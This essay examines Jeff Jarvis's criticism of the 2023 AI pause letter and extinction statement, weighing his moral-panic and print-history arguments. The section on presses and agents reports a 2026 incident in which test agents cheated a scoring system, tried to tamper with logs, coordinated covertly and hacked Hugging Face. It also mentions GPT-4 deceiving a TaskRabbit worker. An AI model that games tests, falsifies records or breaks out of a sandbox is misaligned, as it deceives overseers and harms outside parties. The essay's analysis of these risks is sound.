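# Jeff Jarvis's criticism of the 2023 AI pause letter and extinction statement

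## Jeff Jarvis and the two warnings of 2023

Jeff Jarvis, an American journalist, journalism professor and writer on media history, rejected two prominent warnings about artificial intelligence in 2023. The first, an open letter called "Pause Giant AI Experiments" (the pause letter), asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The second, a one-sentence "Statement on AI Risk" (the extinction statement), ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Jarvis called the statement marketing and the letter a moral panic, meaning public alarm out of proportion to the threat, spread by the press and campaigners.

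Both warnings came out within months of the first mass-market chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4, a large language model (a system trained on huge amounts of text), was the most powerful AI system then available to the public. It led many researchers to predict that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive sooner than they had thought. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. The pause letter appeared two weeks after GPT-4.

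### Jarvis's career

Jarvis came to AI from newspapers and magazines. *Jeff Jarvis*, a Stony Brook University faculty profile, lists him as the creator and founding managing editor of *Entertainment Weekly*, a television critic for *TV Guide* and *People*, Sunday editor of the New York *Daily News*, and president of Advance.net, the online arm of the publisher Advance. In 2005 he joined the new graduate school of journalism at the City University of New York (CUNY), where he ran a center for entrepreneurial journalism. In *Testimony of Jeff Jarvis before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee*, Jarvis (2024) said he had been a journalist for fifty years and a professor for eighteen. By then he had announced his retirement from CUNY, and he is now a visiting professor at Stony Brook.

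His most relevant books here are *The Gutenberg Parenthesis* (2023), a history of the age of print written for its lessons about the internet, and *The Web We Weave* (2024), which urges readers to reclaim the internet from what its subtitle calls "Moguls, Misanthropes, and Moral Panic". He also cohosts two podcasts on AI, *Intelligent Machines* and *AI Inside*, and edits a book series on AI for Bloomsbury. He invited proposals for the series on his blog, in *Posts about artificial intelligence*.

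Jarvis's expertise is in media and how people have received new media before. That gives him some authority on whether press coverage of AI resembles earlier scares, but much less on what AI systems will be able to do. His own ties are also relevant because he questions other people's motives. When he left the City University, he disclosed that Google had supported his center there and wrote that no technology company had ever paid him.

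### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the letter in March 2023. Its staff wrote the text after consulting Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize); Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; and the heads of several AI nonprofits. The other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign.

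The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) calls on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable and include every key actor. If the labs could not arrange that quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, with outside experts auditing compliance, so that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter borrows this very high standard from criminal law but includes no test for meeting it.

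The signers also asked AI developers to work with policymakers on a longer program of regulation. At a minimum it would include:

- new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI;
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power;
- watermarks and records of origin, to help people tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models;
- auditing and certification;
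- legal liability for harm that AI causes;
- public funding for technical research on AI safety;
- well-resourced institutions to cope with economic and political disruption, especially to democracy.

Reporters saw at once that some of this was vague. Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that the signers had not defined a model's "power" or how anyone would verify a pause. The Future of Life Institute answered two days later in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that most researchers accept the total computation used in training as a fair proxy for power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. The institute also stressed that its request was narrow. Research could continue, existing products could stay on the market, and the pause would bind only the handful of developers able to train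 such models.

The letter's reasons are more mixed than its reputation suggests. The word "extinction" appears nowhere in the body of the text. The signers pose four questions: whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda, whether to automate away all jobs, whether to develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether to risk losing control of civilization. Two of those are about familiar social harms and two are about something much stranger. The footnotes have the same mixture. They cite Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a founding text of worry about machines that outthink people, alongside a critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who had warned about bias and other harms of the systems already in use. (Bender promptly objected that those harms had never been about AI being too powerful.)

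The signers argued from these reasons to a pause by pointing to competition between AI labs. They said the labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control", and that such large decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". OpenAI had already partly conceded the point, writing that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and to limit the growth of computing power used for new models. The signers replied, "We agree. That point is now."

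The strongest part of the case for the letter is the institute's explanation of why labs would need it to do what they already thought wise. Its staff believed that the labs wanted to pause, but that each feared falling behind if it stopped alone. A public commitment by all of them would remove that fear. If this is right, the race could continue even though every participant would prefer to slow down, and persuading one company at a time would achieve little. However, the institute was guessing at what the labs privately wanted, and it presented this belief as its own view.

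The institute's staff cited recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from different organisms, as a precedent. Scientists had halted some experiments over safety fears. At a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, they met with government experts, prohibited certain experiments and designed rules for conducting the rest. In the institute's view, the pause built trust and later sped up biotechnology. The letter's footnotes also list human cloning and gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, as cases where society had held back.

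The institute's staff wrote of AGI, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this," but added that the implications would be profound if they were right. For readers who thought AGI was hype, they offered evidence from existing systems. In 2022 researchers had shown that a model built to design drugs could generate novel biochemical weapons. OpenAI's own documentation described how GPT-4 could be prompted into tricking a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit into completing a Captcha. The staff also said that AI's present harms deserved work, including discrimination, misinformation and concentrated economic power, and named regulation they had supported to address such problems.

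Two signers explained their reasons in Perrigo's (2023) *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry's claims, cited "serious near-term and far-term risks" and said corporate responsibility had gone out of fashion just when people needed it most. Simeon Campos, who runs the startup SaferAI, argued that nobody can manage the risks of a system whose inventors do not know how it works or what it can do.

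No pause followed. The labs carried on training larger models.

### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the far shorter *Statement on AI Risk*. The 22-word statement reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." David Krueger, an AI professor at Cambridge, had first proposed the statement.

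In a short preamble to the statement, the center wrote that experts, journalists and the public were already discussing many AI risks, but that people still found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe ones. The statement was meant to "open up discussion" and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took these dangers seriously. A view is common knowledge when the people who hold it also know that the others hold it, so each can speak without seeming a crank.

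Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, put this more bluntly to Roose (2023) in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. He called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their worries only in private, and said that even people in the field wrongly believed there were just "a handful of doomers". The center first showed the sentence to a few well-known researchers. It then reached the major labs, where some employees signed it.

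The extinction statement is decent evidence that many informed people were willing to publicly endorse the worry. It contains no account of how extinction would happen, no probability and no policy. Hendrycks said these omissions were deliberate. He wanted to unite people who disagreed about the specific risks and remedies, and he thought a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message.

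The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives the reasoning behind the statement. In it, Hendrycks said that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19" and argued that it was not too early to set up institutions so that AI would not catch people off guard in the same way. The world had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and he thought AI needed an equal effort. He compared the moment to the conversations among nuclear scientists before the first atomic bomb. The analogy has some force because several of the signers were building the technology they warned about, but it assumes that AI could be as destructive as a nuclear weapon, which skeptics dispute.

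The most common complaint was that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI was already causing. ThePrint's *Mitigating risk of extinction from AI should be global priority* reproduced Hendrycks's reply on Twitter. "Societies can manage multiple risks at once," he wrote; the choice was "not 'either/or' but 'yes/and.'" He added that, from a risk management standpoint, it would be reckless to attend only to present harms and equally reckless to ignore them. His logic seems right to the extent that nothing in the extinction statement requires anyone to neglect bias or misinformation. But his reply does not settle the empirical question of whether newspapers and legislatures have attention to spare.

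In *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, Meyer (2023) asked the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who had signed the statement, whether it might draw attention away from the climate cause. McKibben answered that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier, and was "always hopeful that we might actually address one of these challenges" in good time.

### Who signed which

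The pause letter had more than 1,100 signatures on 29 March, 27,565 by 5 May, and eventually over 33,000, according to Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon join forces against superintelligence development*. The extinction statement started with about 350. The center checked its signatories more carefully, confirming them by email or personal contact, whereas the institute admitted that pranksters had added false names to the pause letter before its planned release.

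Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX and an early funder of OpenAI, was the letter's most famous signatory. He and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who also signed the letter, did not sign the extinction statement at its launch. Marcus signed only the letter.

The heads of the leading labs did the reverse. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI researchers, all signed the extinction statement. When the pause letter came out, Perrigo found no OpenAI employees among its signatories, although Altman's name had briefly appeared on the list. Altman later complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The evidence for Anthropic is a little weaker. Its leaders did not sign the letter, and the institute's long list of prominent signatories includes nobody from the company. A spokesperson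 told Kahn only that it was helpful for people to begin debating different approaches to safety.

Both the letter and the statement, though, had signatories from inside and outside the AI industry. At least three DeepMind employees signed the letter, as did Emad Mostaque, chief executive of Stability AI, who later signed the statement too. Bengio and Russell signed both, as did Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, signed only the statement, having left Google the month it came out so that he could speak more freely. Yann LeCun, who shared the same award and led Meta's AI research, had not signed the statement by the day it came out, and neither had any other Meta leader.

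The executives' position has also changed since then. In July 2026, Amodei and more than 1,100 other people working at AI companies called in a signed letter for ways to slow automated AI development, as SiliconANGLE reported in *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026).

### Jarvis's responses

Jarvis responded to the pause letter and the extinction statement with one short post each. He made his longer arguments in later pieces, usually prompted by something else. In these he accused AI makers who warn of doom of wanting to write the laws that govern them.

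Direct reactions:

- **March 2023, the pause letter:** a post calling the letter a moral panic.
- **May 2023, the extinction statement:** a post linking to Roose's article and dismissing the statement as marketing.

Later writing:

- **2023:** *Artificial General Bullshit*, an essay on AGI, safety and open models (models that anyone may download, run and modify).
- **2024:** *The Web We Weave*, his book on moral panic and the internet.
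- **2026:** a blog post on a paper by LeCun and colleagues, in which Jarvis calls AGI "BS for short".

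## The pause letter as moral panic

In a post, Jarvis called the pause letter "a prime specimen of #MoralPanic", joked "Gutenberg: Stop your presses!" and criticized "attention addicts". TWiT's podcast episode *This Week in Google 709* (2023) lists him as a cohost and the letter as the first topic, but the show notes don't include his remarks.

The joke gives the gist of his objection. Johannes Gutenberg brought printing with movable type to Europe in the 1450s, and Jarvis thinks it as silly to tell AI labs to stop training as it would have been to tell Gutenberg to stop printing. He gave the reasoning eight months later, at a conference on AI governance in San Francisco. The conference prompted his essay *Artificial General Bullshit*, and he also gave a podcast interview there to the World Economic Forum, which hosted it. He mentioned the letter in neither, so they are evidence of how he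 thinks about such warnings and not a reply to the signers. Put together, his argument runs roughly like this:

1. People met earlier media with similar alarm, and the alarm was overblown.
2. The real effects of a new technology take generations to appear.
3. Harm comes from what people do with the technology, and no designer can foresee all of it.
4. A six-month pause could therefore neither foresee the harm nor prevent it.

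### What counts as a moral panic

The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term "moral panic" famous with *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of how Britain reacted to fights between two youth groups, the mods and the rockers, at seaside towns in the mid-1960s. The trouble began with some scuffles and broken windows at Clacton over Easter weekend in 1964, but national newspapers wrote as though gangs had wrecked the town. Police, magistrates and politicians responded to the newspapers' version, and Cohen argued that their response drew bigger crowds to later weekends and hardened the rivalry. He used "folk devils" to mean the people who are seen as the threat in a moral panic.

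The term "moral entrepreneur" comes from Howard Becker's *Outsiders* (1963). Becker argued that an activity becomes deviant only when someone takes the trouble to get a rule made against it. One of his examples was the US Federal Bureau of Narcotics, whose officials gave the press lurid stories before Congress passed a tax on marijuana in 1937. Becker thought that many such crusaders were sincere and even humanitarian, although a crusader who wins may need a new cause. The term therefore describes a social role, and someone in that role may still be right. In his interview with the World Economic Forum, Jarvis applied it to people who say the internet is ruining society, "as if we weren't ruined already".

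In 1994 Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned Cohen's idea into five criteria: concern, hostility toward some group, wide agreement that the threat is real, disproportion, and volatility (panics erupt suddenly and then fade). The pause letter meets only some of them. There was plenty of concern, but hostility is harder to find, since the signers who complained about "unelected tech leaders" included the head of an AI company and several DeepMind employees. The alarm has also lasted. More than three years later, over a thousand people at AI companies were asking for ways to slow AI development.

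Disproportion matters most, and judging it requires some estimate of how large the threat is. In the introduction to a later edition, Cohen wrote that calling something a moral panic does not imply that it is imaginary. He even wondered whether campaigners could deliberately stir up the same kind of alarm about real suffering that people preferred to ignore. So calling the letter a moral panic doesn't show that the danger is small, and Jarvis needs a separate argument for that.

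### Earlier alarms

At the close of the conference, Jarvis said that too much coverage of AI amounted to moral panic, like journalists' earlier panics over the telegraph, talking pictures, radio, television and video games. The list is in the full text of his essay, which appears on his blog and in *Journalism and AI* (2024).

He thinks journalists do this because they see each new medium as a competitor. His best example is radio. In written testimony to the Senate in 2024, he described how American newspaper publishers threatened to stop printing radio program listings unless broadcasters accepted limits on news. Under the agreement they reached in 1933, radio stations could broadcast only two news updates a day, without advertising, and their commentators had to wait twelve hours before discussing an event. Meanwhile the publishers warned that radio endangered democracy. Jarvis thinks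 writers now similarly resent AI because a machine that produces fluent prose in seconds takes away their special status.

This explanation is plausible for newspapers but harder to apply to the letter. A nonprofit's staff wrote it after consulting AI researchers, and neither group was losing readers to ChatGPT. Jarvis would need to attribute some other motive to them, such as the hunger for attention he hinted at in his post.

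Jarvis's argument is stronger on one of the letter's four questions, whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda. He cited a 2020 study of Americans' media habits, both in an essay for the German magazine *Stern* and in *Journalism and AI*. In the study, no age group averaged more than a minute a day with fake news, or more than 0.2% of its total media time. If people saw so little of it, fears that disinformation was overwhelming democracy probably went beyond the evidence. But the data predate tools that let anyone produce convincing text for almost nothing, and a small group could consume a great deal of fake news without raising the average much. The finding also has no bearing on whether people could lose control of an AI system.

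The deeper problem is that Jarvis draws his lesson from a history containing only alarms he regards as false. A list of asbestos, leaded petrol and thalidomide would have led him to the opposite conclusion, that people worry too little and too late. Estimating how often such warnings turn out to be wrong requires counting both the false warnings and the justified ones, and even then much depends on what AI is supposed to resemble. Jarvis compares it with media, and told his interviewer that the internet and AI were "a continuum", while the signers compared it with recombinant DNA and human cloning.

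People do not panic about every new medium, either. Andrew Heisel, writing in *The New York Times* in March 2026, described a search of more than 40,000 articles about the telephone, which included every headline containing "telephone" or "phone" in a newspaper database from the technology's first thirty years. Heisel found "no evidence of panic", although the telephone gave people plenty to dislike. The sociologist Claude Fischer had also found little serious controversy over it.

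The telephone was not on Jarvis's list, so Heisel did not catch him in an error. But the finding weakens the idea that alarm is a reflex, something society does whenever a new machine turns up. If people took the telephone calmly and took AI badly, then the difference needs explaining, and one candidate explanation is that there is more to fear from AI. (Another is that today's press is more excitable. Heisel's search can't tell us which.)

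### Gutenberg's timetable

Jarvis bases part of his case on the history of print. He says that for about fifty years after Gutenberg's Bible, printers mostly imitated scribes. Page numbers, titles and title pages became normal only around 1500, and Luther broke with Rome in 1517. The essay, the modern novel and the newspaper arrived about a century after the printed book took its familiar form, and copyright did not exist until 1710. The technology hardly changed until steam presses arrived in the nineteenth century. Jarvis told the World Economic Forum that, on this timeline, the internet had reached about 1480. People at a conference on the future of print that year would have examined books that still looked handwritten, and could not have predicted the changes that followed.

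This is a serious objection to the letter. If fifty years was not enough to reveal what print was for, six months of meetings would reveal almost nothing about AI. But the signers have a decent answer. They wanted labs and outside experts to use the pause to agree on safety protocols and audits before anyone trained a more powerful system, and people can do that without predicting AI's effects on society.

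Jarvis's timetable also weakens his charge of moral panic. If he is right that nobody in 1480 could say what print would do, then nobody in 2023 could say that the worry about AI was out of proportion, because that too is a forecast. The consistent position would be that we don't know, which is roughly the position the letter's drafters took when they allowed that they might be wrong about AGI. In the interview Jarvis himself said that some people, such as the Catholic Church, "weren't as terrified as they should have been" of the press, which implies that the Church, from its own point of view, would have had reason to call for a pause in 1460.

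Jarvis's comparison with print also depends on what counts as a good outcome. "We figured out print eventually," he said, after a Thirty Years' War, some peasant wars and "lots of problems". The Thirty Years' War killed millions of people. How much of that to blame on print is debatable, but Jarvis counts the war among the troubles of the transition, and he is still reassured because society came through and learned. Learning by trial and error works when people survive the errors. The signers feared an error that humanity might not survive, and society's survival of earlier technologies doesn't rule that out.

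Jarvis said his argument was probably "most vulnerable" to the objection that AI is moving far too fast for a comparison with print. He answered that the change is happening slowly and has barely begun. He found this frightening, because no one knows how far it will go, but also comforting, because "it means we have time". In the essay he added that the pace of adaptation matters more than the pace of invention. He is probably right about effects that depend on millions of people changing their habits. Schools, courts and newspapers will take decades to absorb AI. But loss of control would depend on what a system can do, and it could happen before society has adapted to AI.

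One episode in Jarvis's history closely resembles the pause letter. In 1470 the Latin scholar Niccolò Perotti, offended by a shoddy edition of Pliny, wrote to the pope asking for a learned censor to check every text before printing. People often call this the first demand for censorship of the press. Jarvis hears in it the familiar cry that "something must be done", but he reads Perotti generously, as anticipating editors and publishers, the institutions that would give readers a reason to trust print.

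On that reading, the signers look better than Jarvis allowed. They too wanted expert checks before release and were asking for institutions that did not yet exist. Jarvis could fairly respond that editing and publishing grew up gradually, through people who worked with print, while a censor in Rome would have stifled print. He cited a 1998 paper by James Dewar of the RAND Corporation, who concluded that countries that tried to control the press fell behind, and that it is better to reach a technology's unintended consequences quickly and deal with them. That argument is stronger against heavy, lasting control than against a six-month halt to one kind of training run, with research and existing products continuing.

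### Presses, users and agents

In the interview, Jarvis said of technology, "It's that we can be dangerous with it." He made the same point about safety features in *Artificial General Bullshit*, arguing that even clever designers can't anticipate every malicious use, so nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose machine is safe. Similarly, Gutenberg could not have designed type that prevented people from printing a witch-hunting manual.

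He is surely right about guarantees, and the letter's demand for systems that are "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" is exposed to this criticism. But imperfect safeguards can still prevent a lot of harm, and Jarvis says that developers should keep trying to build them. It also matters how much damage a user can do. At the conference, the members of his discussion group listed "inventing new diseases" among the evils that AI might enable. If that is a real possibility, the fact that a human would be giving the orders is not very comforting, and it gives governments a reason to care about which machines exist as well as about how people behave. (Who should pay when someone misuses a model is a separate argument.)

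The print analogy fails more plainly for machines that act. A press left alone prints nothing, whereas AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July 2026, a large group of agents acted in ways that nobody at OpenAI had sanctioned while the company was running them through ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Each agent was in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the others. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes what the research groups METR and Redwood Research found. Within four hours, the agents had developed a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then worked together for days on ways to get the scoring system to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board, through which they coordinated a hack of Hugging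 Face, a platform where people share AI models.

Two METR staff members and Greenblatt, who works at Redwood Research, spent only six days in total at OpenAI's premises for the investigation, according to the full report as reposted by beSpacific (2026). OpenAI could redact the text, but the investigators wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the cases they flagged.

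Jarvis could rightly call this a human failure, because people at OpenAI chose to train agents in hacking and relied on sandboxes that failed to contain them. That is a good reason to hold the company responsible. But his third step requires the danger to lie in what users set out to do, not just in someone's carelessness. Here the agents attacked another company's systems in pursuit of a test score, and no malicious user directed them. Jarvis had anticipated the issue in his November 2023 essay, where he wrote that before people let AI agents go off on their own, "we must trust them". That condition is sensible, and it is much closer to the letter's position than to his joke about Gutenberg.

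### Jarvis on AGI

Jarvis's criticism rests on his conviction that what the signers feared is a fantasy. In *Artificial General Bullshit*, written the week OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, he said that the company's claim to be building AGI was bullshit, as were its board members' belief in AI doom and the output of ChatGPT. But he allowed that people should take AI's abilities seriously, "even with wonder", as well as the debate over its safety and speed of development.

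Jarvis had some reason to distrust the chatbots of the time. That year he had attended a New York court hearing for a lawyer who had filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. His praise for Gary Marcus in the essay as "a welcome voice of sanity" is odder, because Marcus had signed the pause letter. A person could plainly doubt the hype about AGI and still want the labs to stop for six months.

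Jarvis returned to the subject in a 2026 blog post about a paper by Yann LeCun and three colleagues. They argue that human intelligence is not general, since people are good at only some things. Because energy is finite, they expect a system that uses it to learn a limited set of tasks to outperform one that spreads it over an endless number. They therefore recommend building specialized systems. Jarvis adds that LeCun expects these to be safer because their makers can limit what they do.

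The first part of this argument is mostly about the meaning of "AGI." A machine doesn't need unlimited abilities to be worrying. AGI in the ordinary sense only has to match people, which is easier because people's own abilities are uneven. The energy argument is a reason to prefer specialized systems, but it doesn't show that broad ones will fail. If narrow systems are safer because they are easier to limit, then the labs building broad ones have chosen the riskier path, which is close to what the signers were saying.

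Some AI builders shared part of Jarvis's skepticism. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026, both LeCun and Demis Hassabis said that large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" AGI. But Hassabis had also signed the extinction statement, so he evidently did not think that the distance made the risk negligible. By December 2026, AI was writing most of the leading labs' code and had proved mathematical conjectures that had defeated people for decades, some of them in proofs that a computer had checked line by line. Jarvis's 2023 verdict on ChatGPT's output, "It's all hallucinations", does not describe this work.

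Jarvis can still fairly reply that capability alone does not establish a risk of extinction. To kill everyone, a system that can prove theorems would also have to pursue something incompatible with human survival, get hold of the means, and keep people from stopping it. Each of these needs its own argument. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to get a better score, and people discovered the break-in and investigated. Jarvis, following LeCun, thinks that even intelligent machines will have "plugs to pull". Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, put the skeptics' complaint well at the San Francisco conference when he said he could no more prove that AI won't wipe us out than that radio waves won't attract murderous aliens.

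Ng's comparison was fairer in 2023 than it is now. No one has ever seen a radio signal bring aliens, but agents have now escaped their sandboxes and tried to falsify the record. That is still a long way from extinction, but the signers of the pause letter asked about losing control of civilization, which need not mean extinction, and they asked for a six-month pause. The charge of moral panic depends on how large that risk must be to justify six months, and neither Jarvis nor the signers gave a figure.

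## The extinction statement and the signers' motives

Jarvis reacted to the extinction statement twice on 30 May 2023, the day it came out. In a post linking to Roose's article, he criticized the signers' motives, writing, "Their macho chest-thumping is pure marketing." On LinkedIn, he complained about "media's credulity" in taking the signers seriously. He did not argue for either criticism until later.

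The next day's episode of *This Week in Google*, which Jarvis cohosted, began with the statement. The show notes, TWiT's *Clean As a Whistle* (2023), link to Pessimists Archive, a collection of old scares about new technology. That is close to Jarvis's own theme, but the notes list only topics and links, so they don't show what he said. Kirkus Reviews describes his 2024 book, *The Web We Weave*, as treating AI, social media and the internet as victims of a moral panic. The alarmists in that description include politicians, academics and newspaper pundits, most of whom do not sell AI.

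### Whom reporters quote

Six months after the statement, Jarvis explained his complaint about the press in the essay *Artificial General Bullshit*, which *Journalism and AI* reproduces. He wrote that journalists too often quote "the same boys who are making AI" instead of the scholars who study it. His example was Geoffrey Hinton, whom *The New Yorker* had just interviewed after *60 Minutes* and many others. He asked where Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's ethical AI team, and the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major were. The pause letter had cited their "stochastic parrots" paper, a critique of language models. He accused politicians of the same neglect, since Congress had invited Altman to speak and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had shared a stage with Musk.

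Jarvis was at least partly right that a few famous people were taken to represent everyone else. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) observed in *Why They're Worried* that the public heard from Musk and from Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, about the pause letter, but almost nobody asked the other signatories what they thought. University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* describes a paper in which academic ethicists also blamed reporters for inviting the doomsayers. Some of the coverage was lurid. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* recalls a June 2023 *TIME* cover that read "THE END OF HUMANITY".

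But at least one magazine did quote the critics. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* quotes Dylan Baker, an engineer at the research institute Gebru founded, who called the extinction statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Two months earlier, the magazine's article on the pause letter, *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, had focused on Bender and the philosopher Émile Torres. Two articles from one magazine don't show what the press as a whole did. That would require a count of who was quoted where, which Jarvis didn't offer.

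Hinton was also an awkward example for Jarvis's argument. He no longer worked for Google, and his research had helped create the technology, so there was a fairly good reason to interview him.

Credulity is a different failing from quoting the wrong people, since a reporter could interview only AI executives and still press them hard. The week after the statement, the Columbia Journalism Review reminded its readers that the signers didn't necessarily agree about the threat or the remedy. Reporters who presented the signatures as hundreds of people endorsing the same scenario were misleading people. However, the statement was a single bare sentence, so reporters could check little beyond who had signed it and what the signers stood to gain.

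### Salesmen or believers

Jarvis wrote most fully about motives in *Demote the doomsters*, a 2024 post that appears on his blog in *Posts about ai*. He was responding to a paper in *Science* whose 25 authors warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over AI systems". He said it was becoming impossible to separate talk of AI safety from the egos of the men doing the talking, whom he called male, white and wealthy. He then wrote the boast that he heard behind their warnings. In it, an AI maker announces that his machine will destroy worlds and concludes, "So invest in me." (The imaginary speaker also wants to write the laws that will govern him.)

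The reasoning is that a warning about a product's power also advertises that power. An investor who believes that a machine could end civilization will probably also believe that it can do routine work such as customer service. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, whom Popular Science quoted, made the same argument, comparing the signers to people shouting "hold me back!" and calling it bluffing. RealClearWorld's *Stop the AI Panic* (2026) adds that such warnings cast AI's makers as modern Oppenheimers, "simultaneously heroes and Cassandras". Hendrycks had already quoted Oppenheimer when promoting the statement.

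However, in the same post Jarvis described OpenAI as full of "true believers" in AGI and in the risk of extinction. He thought the safety team members who had recently left were the most fervent, but wrote that "everyone there seems to be in the same cult". The previous November he had accused OpenAI's board members of belonging to a "cult of effective altruism". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of its members consider AI one of the world's most pressing problems.

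The same person can exaggerate a danger for profit, like a salesman, and believe the danger is real, like a cultist. A founder might sincerely fear what her company is building and also notice that saying so impresses investors. Rushkoff seems to have had such a mixture in mind when he said of the signers, "They mean well. Most of them." But combining the two motives makes Jarvis's criticism very hard to refute, since an executive who warns of extinction can be dismissed as a salesman and an employee who resigns over safety as a cultist. To test the criticism, we need to ask what each motive would lead people to do.

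### TESCREAL

Jarvis's name for the cult's beliefs is TESCREAL, an acronym that Gebru and Torres use for seven overlapping ideologies:

- **Transhumanism:** people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology.
- **Extropianism:** an early, mostly libertarian form of transhumanism.
- **Singularitarianism:** machine intelligence will soon improve itself so fast that it transforms the world, and people should help bring this about safely.
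- **Cosmism:** intelligence should spread through the universe.
- **Rationalism:** here, an online community that tries to reason better and has worried about AI for two decades.
- **Effective altruism.**
- **Longtermism:** improving the far future is a key moral priority.

Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies share members, funders and roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and that together they drive the race to build AGI. Torres told Popular Science that longtermists "hyped-up AGI as this messianic thing", that billionaires believed them and companies began building what they thought were its precursors, and that the speed then frightened the longtermists. Jarvis interviewed Torres on his podcast, told his readers to look the term up, and scolded reporters who had covered the departures from OpenAI without looking it up.

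This theory is attractive because it explains why many of the people most afraid of AGI are also building it. If you think AGI will bring either paradise or extinction, it makes some sense to want to build it and to be terrified of building it badly.

The main objection to the acronym is that it groups together people who disagree about nearly everything that matters here. Some transhumanists want to build AGI as fast as possible, while many effective altruists want to slow it down. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist". Gebru and Torres can answer that these people disagree but share intellectual roots, and as intellectual history that may be right. But shared roots don't explain why a particular person signed the statement. Bill McKibben signed it, and in 2003 he had published *Enough*, a book against the transhumanist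 program. People can also object to human extinction without being longtermists, since it would kill everybody now alive.

Freethink makes the narrower and better claim that the rationalist and effective altruist communities have shaped the discussion of AI risk and that reporters should mention this. Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to effective altruism, had given the Center for AI Safety millions of dollars. Readers of stories about the statement would reasonably have wanted to know about the funding, though it wouldn't have told them whether the center was right.

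### What salesmen would do

In late 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely reviewed public statements by the chiefs of the big technology companies and found that they generally played down fears about AI. One would expect the reverse from the companies with the most AI to sell if warnings of extinction were mainly a way to sell it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had said in 2016 that fears of a takeover were "more hysterical" than valid. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips for training large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. Nvidia's market value had risen from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in two years, so it evidently did not need warnings of extinction to attract investors.

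Lovely found only one current head of a big technology company, Musk, who said outright that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Sundar Pichai of Google came closest among the others, conceding that humanity might lose control of the technology. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, did sign the extinction statement. Zuckerberg apparently thought such talk was bad for business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone it down, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI.

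This is good evidence against the idea that Big Tech in general profits from predictions of doom, but weaker evidence against Jarvis's criticism, which was aimed at the labs whose heads signed. Microsoft sells software to cautious corporate customers and already had plenty of money. OpenAI in its early years had neither those customers nor that money, and describing AI as the most important and dangerous technology in history could have helped it recruit and raise funds, even if the same description would have embarrassed Amazon.

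Altman's public statements fit more than one explanation of his motives, and I don't think they can settle which is right. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He signed the extinction statement in May 2023. By that November he was saying, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct," and his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* did not mention extinction. If he had been warning in order to raise money, one might expect him to keep doing it while OpenAI was raising more than ever. But a cynic can say that he used the fear while it was useful and dropped it once investors and regulators became more important. He may also have changed his mind.

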